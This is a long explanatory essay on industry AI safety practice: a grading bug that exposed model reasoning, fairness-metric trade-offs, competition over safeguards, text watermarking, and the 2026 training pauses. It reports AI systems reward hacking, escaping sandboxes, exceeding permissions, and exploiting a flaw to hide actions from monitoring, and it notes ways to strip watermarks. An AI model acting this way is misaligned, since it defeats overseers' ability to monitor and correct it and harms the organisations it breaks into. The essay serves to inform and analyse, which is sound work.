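In the largest error, the scoring code was mistakenly given the model's reasoning. One person could have found this in an afternoon if they knew the reasoning wasn't supposed to be there. Anthropic's other checks were for different problems. Before training, Anthropic reviewed its environments for flaws that a model could exploit and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. During training, it monitored the model's behaviour, and a key part of the monitor reliably caught about 90% of the reward hacks in a test. A monitor like this can work well and still miss an error in what text the scoring code receives.

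Random reading is a poor way to find rare errors, so Redwood also proposes an automatic test. A program changes only the chain of thought in an episode and scores the episode again. If the score changes by more than the grader's usual variation, the reward depends on the reasoning. Developers could run this test on every environment before training, so that an environment used in one episode out of 10,000 would be checked as thoroughly as a common one. The test could still miss a very weak effect, because language-model graders don't always give the same score twice. Deleting the reasoning before any scoring code receives the episode would be stricter, since a mistake in one environment couldn't then expose the reasoning to the grader.

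Detecting serving faults requires checks on the live system. After the postmortem, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production servers and had developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also added a test for unexpected characters. Running safety evaluations on those servers would show whether the safeguards still work in production.

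Redwood estimates that somebody could have noticed the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours, and that one person could have built a process to catch most faulty environments before training in a couple of weeks. Redwood is an outsider, and its estimates may not include the work of maintaining the process as environments change. Even if the check took several times as much work, it would be a small part of training a frontier model, but a company would still have to assign someone to do it.

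## Engineering culture and the position of safety teams

Someone who checks a training pipeline needs time for the work and the authority to stop a run or launch when the check fails. Most evidence on whether companies provide either comes from research on *responsible AI* (RAI), the industry's name for work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety in AI products.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. Researchers interviewed people in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants, and used surveys in 28. Only two studies included a controlled experiment, and only three included observation of people at work. The review is therefore strong evidence of what practitioners say about their companies, but weaker evidence of what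 the companies do. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, although their conclusions are unfavorable to the industry.

### From volunteers to formal roles

*Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) is the usual starting point for comparison. It draws on interviews with 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, and on a survey of 267 practitioners. In the survey, 21% said their team gave fairness "a lot" or "a great deal" of priority, and 36% said it gave none. Teams often learned of serious problems from customers or the press. One engineer said you put the model out and find out "if someone raises hell online". Interviewees often worked on fairness in their own time, and most said their companies didn't generally reward them for it.

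Holstein and colleagues sought out teams whose products had attracted bad publicity, so their interviewees were probably more motivated than most. Ordinary teams may have done even less.

Much has changed since then, according to Deng and colleagues. Studies published from 2023 onwards describe engineers, designers and policy analysts with responsible AI (RAI) in their job descriptions, and teams that regularly test for fairness. For some staff, documenting how a model behaves now counts towards their performance targets. Before 2022, many participants had never heard of *fairness toolkits*, free software that measures how a model treats different groups, until a researcher showed them one. Later participants were often already using them and had adapted them to their own work.

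Most of these comparisons are between different groups of people, some years apart. Vaast made a better comparison by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They had noticed a general shift towards treating AI ethics as important. But this is a finding about attitudes, and even hiring a fairness specialist doesn't necessarily make a company's products fairer.

### Why launches come first

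Of the 161 papers Deng and colleagues reviewed, more than 120 report that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. More than 120 also report that practitioners lack the expertise or training they need. These figures count an interview study with a dozen people the same as a survey of a thousand, and researchers who set out to study obstacles are likely to hear about some. But the complaint about priorities appears from 2019 to 2025, even though formal roles became more common over that period.

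Because responsible AI (RAI) work has low priority, the teams doing it are understaffed and often have to fit their tests into the time and budget that a product team has left over. Some practitioners said they could manage only surface-level checks for bias. Startups find this work even harder because they are trying to survive and rarely have a dedicated RAI team.

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners and found that companies mostly acted in response to outside pressure, with nobody clearly accountable for the results. Participants in a workshop on the findings recommended letting people at several levels of a company veto a product. A person's judgement could then stop a product, as a failing score on a blocking evaluation does.

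The people Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* generally had no such power. Of the 25 interviewees, 21 mainly worked on or studied AI ethics. They described their colleagues as friendly and willing to help, but product managers controlled the time and money, and senior leaders set the launch dates. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when any serious change would delay the launch.

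Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director who didn't work on ethics. He said he had never needed the fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and launch metrics, and fairness problems rarely surfaced. Academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

Company targets made the problem worse. One interviewee had interned at a business that depended on user engagement. His team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving harmful activity alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw anyone find evidence that strong. But the effect of a feature that increases engagement can be measured within days. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on in place of formal authority. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

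When safety teams lack authority, their members personally bear the risk of challenging a product. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to be the person telling teams to cancel a product just before launch, with no protection if those teams objected. Others found safer ways to work. One woman, for example, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product.

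Her approach fits what happened with the alignment methods that reached products quickly, which all made the product better or cheaper too. It is much less useful when the right decision is to delay or to leave AI out of a feature, as several interviewees thought some companies should have done.

These accounts come from people who were willing to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Staff with grievances may have been more willing to take part, though those with the most serious ones may have been too worried to. The director's interview is useful because he had no complaint and still described a launch process in which the fairness team played no part.

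### Tools that don't fit the work

More than 100 of the reviewed papers report that responsible AI tools and guidance are too abstract for everyday development. Some of the mismatch starts in the research. At the time of Holstein and colleagues' study, most academic work on fairness treated the training data as fixed and tried to correct the algorithm, while product teams usually preferred to change the data. Among survey respondents whose teams had tried to fix a fairness problem, 73% said they had collected more training data.

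Many published methods also require the race or gender of each person in the data, which companies often don't have. US schools, for example, typically can't share this information with the makers of educational software. A team working on automated hiring tried to guess applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but the results were unreliable and it decided not to use them. The published methods may have been sound, but the team couldn't get the data they required, so it was reasonable not to adopt them.

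Toolkits also leave out the question of who has the authority to act on their results. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), an analysis of 27 AI ethics toolkits, found that most presented ethics as technical work for individual practitioners and didn't deal with how organisations make decisions. An engineer can use such a toolkit to show that a model treats two groups differently and still have no authority to delay the model's release.

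Better paperwork doesn't necessarily make teams pay more attention to responsible AI (RAI). For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing an organisation that already had RAI templates, training and a governance team. One data scientist completed only the section of a template on data sources, which she needed for her own task, and skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team filled in its templates after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied.

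Nahar and colleagues tried to interest practitioners in possible harms by using language models to write short stories about unexpected harm from the kind of system each person was building. In one, maintenance software neglects a lift because only one employee, who is disabled, uses it. In a trial with 29 practitioners, those who read these stories spent about ten times as long looking for possible harms as those who read ordinary examples, and found five times as many new categories of harm. The trial didn't test whether anyone went on to build a safer product, and interest could fade once the stories become familiar.

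### Fairness measures that can't all be equal

Even a motivated engineer with a working toolkit has to decide which measure of fairness to use. That choice can affect whether a program appears fair, as shown by a dispute over COMPAS, which predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have been rated high-risk. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

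Both claims were correct. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that four quantities are always linked:

False-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the *base rate*, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV is the *positive predictive value*, the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. The miss rate is the share of reoffenders whom the program rates low risk, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high risk.

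Suppose a program has a predictive value of 70% and a miss rate of 30% in two groups of 1,000 people, but half of group A reoffends and only 30% of group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders rated high risk | 350 | 210 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 150 | 90 |
| Predictive value | 70% | 70% |
| Miss rate | 30% | 30% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 13% |

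A person in group A who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk rating as a similar person in group B. The developer could lower group A's false-positive rate to 13% and keep the predictive value at 70%, but the program would then miss 70% of group A's reoffenders. In the COMPAS data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With the example's predictive value and original miss rate, the false-positive rates would be 31% and 19%.

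This conflict can be avoided only when base rates are equal or in special cases, such as a program that never raises a false alarm. Otherwise somebody has to choose which inequality to accept, and the formula doesn't settle which one. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical idea, not a statistical one. False positives do serious harm when a high-risk rating leads to a longer sentence, but when it leads to extra support, the people it misses may lose more.

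### How a legal question became a ratio

Product teams often want a simple answer. One interviewee told Ali and colleagues that when he recommended fairness toolkits to engineers, they asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" The 80% figure comes from American employment law, where it has a much narrower purpose.

US law recognises *disparate impact*, which occurs when a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage even though nobody intended it. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) describes how courts examine such a claim. Plaintiffs have to choose a suitable comparison population, show a statistically significant difference and connect it to the practice. The employer can then argue that the practice is necessary for the business.

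Federal agencies also had a rule of thumb for hiring. They generally treated a selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group as evidence of disparate impact if it was less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Regulators with few resources used the rule outside court, while courts gave more weight to tests of statistical significance.

In 2015, computer scientists turned the rule of thumb into a definition, under which any set of yes-or-no decisions has disparate impact if the minority group's success rate is at most 80% of the majority's. The definition dropped the legal steps and the restriction to hiring. It also compared the minority group with the majority instead of with the most successful group, which isn't always the majority.

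The ratio can mislead in both directions. If a company hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6 and the company fails, although the difference could easily be chance. If it hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82 and it passes, although chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. The result also depends on which outcome the team counts. A bank that approves 98% of men's loan applications and 90% of women's passes easily with a ratio of 0.92, but it refuses women five times as often.

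Six of the seven toolkits that Watkins and colleagues examined suggested the 80% threshold, including IBM's AI Fairness 360 and a commercial tool for checking mortgage lending. Another of the six, Aequitas, also applied it to other measures, such as false-positive rates, and gave models that met it a "pass". Microsoft's Fairlearn was the exception. Its developers suggested no threshold and warned against moving a measure from one setting to another. But one data scientist who couldn't find a threshold in Fairlearn used the 80% threshold from AI Fairness 360 instead.

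A simple ratio can be useful because it is easy to calculate and helps a team notice some problems it would otherwise miss. Regulators used the rule in much this way, as a reason to look more closely. It is a mistake to treat a pass as proof that the model is fair or legal.

Deng and colleagues report that Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues found in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023) that many practitioners ran every metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then tried to justify the model with the ones they had picked. By Chouldechova's formula, when base rates differ between groups, some measures can be equal across them while others can't, so a team that chooses its measure after seeing the results has a good chance of finding one that looks fair. The team could avoid this by choosing its measure beforehand, based on what the product will do to people.

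Attempts to correct a model can go wrong too. Some participants in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) tried to remove bias by deleting each person's sex from the data. A model can often infer sex from other details, and the deletion makes it harder for the team to check whether the model treats men and women differently.

Researchers developed fairness metrics to find unfair treatment, but some product teams used them to defend a model they had already built, which is a clear case of distortion. One practitioner told Balayn and colleagues that fairness was "just a small checkbox" for many companies.

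### How far this applies to frontier laboratories

Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether these findings carry over to companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, because most of the studies concern older systems that sort or score people. The fairness metrics probably carry over least, because they count yes-or-no decisions and a chatbot's answer to an open question isn't one. But Chouldechova's formula does apply to the filters around a chatbot. If one group of users sends more harmful requests than another, a filter with the same predictive value and miss rate for both will block the first group's harmless requests more often.

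The findings about launches and targets are more likely to apply. OpenAI trusted good test results over its expert testers' doubts when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. This resembles what an ethics worker described in one of the interview studies. Redwood Research suspects that nobody at Anthropic had the job of checking every training environment. If so, that would also resemble problems described in the studies.

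Safety researchers at these companies seem to have advantages that most RAI staff lack. Some of them develop the post-training methods used in the products, so they don't have to persuade another team to adopt their work. Companies have also put safety ahead of a launch when the danger was severe enough. Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before release, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Neither example shows that staff working on less dramatic problems, such as flattery or emotional dependence, have the same influence.

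Some companies have written protections for employees who raise concerns. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's policy 90% for encouraging staff to speak up, but 50% for its wider risk culture. Under the policy at that time, employees could anonymously report violations to the executive in charge of it, or to the board if the report was about that executive. Anthropic also promised to protect people from retaliation and not to use contracts that would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

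On paper, this deals with the personal risk that Ali and colleagues' interviewees described, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop a launch. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, describes a good safety culture as one in which a junior pilot can overrule a senior one when safety requires it. It argues that whether this changes what happens depends on authority, incentives and how an organisation makes decisions.

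Outsiders can read a company's policy for reporting safety concerns but can't see what happens to the reports. Former employees provide some of this information, especially those who resign over a company's commercial direction, but people who stayed may have had different experiences. Deng and colleagues recommend placing researchers inside companies for long periods. Each company could take the simpler step of publishing how many safety concerns its staff raised in a year and how many of those concerns delayed or changed a release.

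## Pressure from customers, investors and competitors

Even a safety team with the authority to stop a launch works for a company that must keep its customers, satisfy its investors and keep up with its rivals. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield argued that competition can lead AI companies to invest less in safety than they would all prefer.

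### Why two firms may both skip a safeguard

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose two firms each earn 10, and a safeguard costs 1 to run. If only one firm uses it, customers who dislike its refusals or delays move to the other firm, which shifts 3 in earnings to that firm. Each firm that skips the safeguard makes a serious accident more likely. This costs both firms an average of 2 each, because an accident would damage trust in the whole industry.

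| | Firm B uses it | Firm B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A uses it | A earns 9, B earns 9 | A earns 4, B earns 11 |
| Firm A skips it | A earns 11, B earns 4 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

If B uses the safeguard, A earns 11 by skipping it and 9 by using it. If B skips it, A earns 6 by skipping it too and 4 by using it. Either way, A does better by skipping, and so does B, so both skip and earn 6, though each would earn 9 if both used the safeguard. Either firm would therefore accept a rule that required both to use it, but neither gains by using it alone. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

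Let c be the cost of the safeguard, s the earnings that move to a firm that skips it, and h the expected loss that a firm brings on itself by skipping. In this model a firm skips whenever

c + s > h

The argument fails if any of these numbers changes enough. Legal liability raises h. If courts made a careless firm pay another 3 for the harm it caused, it would earn 8 instead of 11 by skipping the safeguard alone, and both firms would use the safeguard. Reputation has a similar effect if the public blames the firm that had the accident rather than the whole industry. Buyers who demand safety, as a hospital might, can make s negative because they leave a firm that skips the safeguard. c is negative for a safeguard that improves the product, so competition gave companies no reason to hold back methods such as deliberative alignment.

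The table includes only the firms' earnings. If accidents mostly hurt other people and h is below 0.5, both firms earn more when neither uses the safeguard. They would then have no reason to agree on a rule, no matter how much the public needed one.

### Watermarks in text

OpenAI faced a choice much like this one over *watermarking*, which hides a statistical pattern in a model's text that a program can later detect. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) describe a simple version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks each token, a program uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The lists change at every step, so a reader sees nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

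Human writers know nothing about the lists, so they use green tokens only as often as chance would produce. The detector measures how far a text departs from that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 140 of a text's 200 tokens are green. About 100 would be green by chance, so z is 40/7.07, or about 5.7. A person would produce a count that high roughly once in 100 million texts. If 14 of 20 tokens are green, the share is the same, but about 6% of human texts of that length would have at least that many. The method therefore needs a fairly long passage. It also works poorly where the model has little choice of words, as in a list of capital cities.

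In *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT. OpenAI Hasn't Released It* (Wall Street Journal, August 2024), Seetharaman and Barnum reported that OpenAI had debated a text watermark for about two years, and that the tool had been ready for about one. According to internal documents, it was 99.9% accurate when there was enough text. One survey for OpenAI found that people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one. But in another survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if OpenAI added a watermark and a rival didn't, although people don't always do what they say in surveys.

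OpenAI gave different reasons in its post *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online*. It said the watermark survived light paraphrasing, but that people could remove it by translating the text, having another model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to insert a special character between words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI also worried that detection would stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. These concerns are reasonable and would apply even if OpenAI had no competitors, whereas the survey answer depends on what a rival does.

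Google, by contrast, published its method for watermarking text and released the code. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, October 2024) describes the system, SynthID-Text, which draws several candidate tokens according to the model's usual probabilities. A function based on a secret key and the preceding tokens scores each candidate. The system then compares the candidates in pairs and keeps the higher-scoring one, settling ties at random, until one is left. As a result, watermarked text contains more high-scoring tokens than chance would produce.

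Google tested the system on about 20 million Gemini answers, with and without the watermark. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by no more than 0.02 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the watermark didn't noticeably lower the quality of the answers. But users who don't know that an answer has a watermark can't leave because of it, so the test doesn't address the problem in OpenAI's survey. Their reaction would also depend on who could check the text. When Google announced a detection portal in May 2025, it first offered access to early testers.

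A law can remove the competitive problem by requiring the same thing of every company. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, as far as this is technically feasible, with exceptions for uses such as routine editing. The duty took effect in August 2026, with a few extra months for systems already on the market. China has required labels on AI-generated content, including text, since September 2025. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. None of these laws can stop someone from running a freely available model on their own computer with the watermark switched off.

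### Computing power for alignment

Competition also affects how a company divides its resources. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

Ten months later, OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* that the company had never delivered the promised share. About half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI has not published figures that would confirm or refute this. But Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes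 struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

The 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promise was of a fixed amount, though it could sound like a lasting share. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have become less significant as the company grew. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) that the company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 figure. This is a rough estimate, because "secured" may have included capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

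### Less time for testing

Former and current staff have also described safety tests rushed to meet launch dates. In *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024), the Washington Post reported that OpenAI tested the original GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in about a week, and that it had invited staff to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

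Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to test new models, compared with several months in the past (Criddle, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, 2025). OpenAI had allowed six months to test GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one tester recalled that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. METR also wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time before its release in April 2025.

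OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its work more efficient. That could well be true of tests for known problems, because a computer can run thousands of them overnight. Automation helps less with finding unexpected problems, because people need time to explore. Former staff also told Criddle that OpenAI often tested an earlier version of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical, but the public had no way to check.

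These reports describe pressure to meet launch dates more than direct decisions to weaken a test. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update does not show that a rival's plans influenced the launch. For other launches, outsiders usually know only that the tests were short and that competitors were close behind.

### Promises that depend on competitors

The companies make the competition argument more openly in their written policies. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic said it would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

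Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change in Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (Perrigo, 2026). He said it made little sense for the company to make binding commitments alone while competitors raced ahead, and that stopping would not help anyone. Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers pause, the least careful ones will set the pace. The company also said that governments had been slow to act and that it could not meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. Instead of the old promise, it committed to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving its safeguards.

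A pause by Anthropic could affect safety as well as revenue. If its models are safer than its competitors', a pause could leave the public using less safe ones. But every company can believe its own models are safer, and if they all act on that belief, none will pause. This argument against pausing also omits the effect of Anthropic's own models on the race, since each new one gives competitors something to catch up with.

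OpenAI had added a similar exception to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The company said it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It reasoned that such a release would already have raised the risk to the world, limiting how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, and then announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

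The conditions make the clause less permissive than it first appears, but OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met them. OpenAI's rewrite of the framework could also alter the clause. Both companies' changes are a form of weakening because, even if the safeguards stay the same, users lose the assurance that a company will keep them whatever its competitors do.

### The pauses of 2026

Several times in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each accepted the cost of a safeguard unilaterally, which a company never does in the simple two-firm table.

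| Date | Company | What it stopped or delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks for the environments |
| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No end date given |
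| November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks |

The August pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI used it to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), this work caused significant costs and delays to research. The monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold longer, until 28 August.

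Sam Altman said the whole field would have to agree on shared safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. On 19 August, Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause. But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments, a narrower step than stopping the main training of a model.

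OpenAI stopped training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents attack its own systems. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

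The pause led to real repairs, but outsiders can't yet say whether they were enough. According to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, a separate review by METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards when it spoke to the reviewers, who had not verified the fixes.

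Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a bigger sacrifice for OpenAI than either pause, since it meant giving up a planned product. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that the company had shelved the release, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In the tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. A customer would also have noticed an agent exceeding its permissions, so in this case safety and product quality were both reasons to shelve the model.

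### Why the companies stopped

Most of these decisions came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, and by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In the model's terms, h had become large and OpenAI was bearing much of it. This suggests that a company can put safety first without any agreement with its rivals once the danger is visible and publicly linked to that company. It is weak evidence about slower harms that are hard to trace to one company, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

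OpenAI may also have had less reason than usual to fear losing customers, because it already had more demand than it could serve. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because it was short of computing capacity. Still, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

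Anthropic's delay in November is harder to explain as a reaction to an accident, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. The company moved the start of training from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment, and said it would wait longer if progress was too slow. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

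Mathur also reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety work. It had already moved dozens from teams that train and run its models. A company gives up more by reassigning staff than by making a promise, because those people would otherwise have been building the next product.

Nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic voluntarily delayed a model. The two decisions are compatible because management can still choose to wait without a promise. But nobody outside the company can rely on it to do so, or hold it to a condition for resuming.

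Both companies have also asked for limits that would apply to everyone, as one would expect from the two-firm table. Amodei wants regulators to be able to block training and releases that pose unacceptable risks. At a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause alongside rival laboratories, Siddiqui writes, citing Bloomberg. Agreement is difficult even among companies that say they want it. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed in November, and predicts that OpenAI will find out how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree. Rules can also favour the companies that propose them, if smaller rivals can't afford to comply. OpenAI maintains that competition gives people more choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

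### Anthropic's new shareholders

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and ended the day with a market value of $1.75 trillion (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that day that the company would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Legal experts told NPR that concern for the share price could still affect decisions such as whether to delay a risky model (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026).

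Anthropic's structure gives safety some protection. It is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' interests with its social mission. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the company, can appoint four of the company's seven directors. However, the seven founders can dissolve the trust if they all agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could use this power in a dispute over whether to hold a model back for more tests. They would have a lot of money at stake, since employees hold an estimated $232 billion of Anthropic's shares.

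Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, a better result in this first test than the critics had feared. One day's price isn't enough to tell what investors thought of the delay, because other news may have moved the shares, and the same essay called for laws that would slow competitors too. But the delay clearly didn't cause a sharp fall, which would have made the next delay harder to defend.

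### Disagreement between staff and management

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many staff at both companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. She drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought researchers could solve the control problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Researchers and employees told her they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several said their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

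Mills did not name these sources, and worried staff are more likely than others to talk to a reporter, so her article can't show how common these views are. The companies disputed that they were ignoring the problem. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even when doing so was costly.

One proposal is to keep the most capable models inside the companies. That would protect the public from misuse but not from a model that escapes its test environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* acknowledges that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, warns in Gioino's *We can't trust them completely* (2026) that companies often run their models internally without key safeguards. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards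 off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic's models were also running without the monitoring used on public versions when they broke into three organisations during tests. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes a week in February when safety researchers resigned from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Mrinank Sharma, first author of the Constitutional Classifiers paper, left Anthropic and wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen there how hard it is to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in the New York Times that people had told the chatbot their private fears and beliefs, and that advertising would give the company a reason to exploit them.

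In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", the Los Angeles Times reports. Amodei responded with an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and for independent evaluators inside AI companies. METR later reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

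## The lack of technical standards

Companies can withdraw their safety promises fairly easily, and even while a promise stands, outsiders often have no agreed way to check whether a product meets it. A *technical standard* is an agreed document that sets out what a product must do or how to measure it. Researchers might report that a defence blocks most prompt injections. To turn that finding into a standard, a committee would have to define which attacks count, how to test for them and what failure rate is too high. A hospital could then reject any assistant that failed the test, without having to read the research. NIST's guidelines on differential privacy partly do this for one property, but nothing similar exists for alignment.

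### How researchers changed TLS 1.3

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects traffic between a browser and a website, is a good example of a standard that brought research into products. It lets the browser and the website agree on a secret key even if an attacker can read and alter their messages, and it lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body that writes internet standards, maintains TLS.

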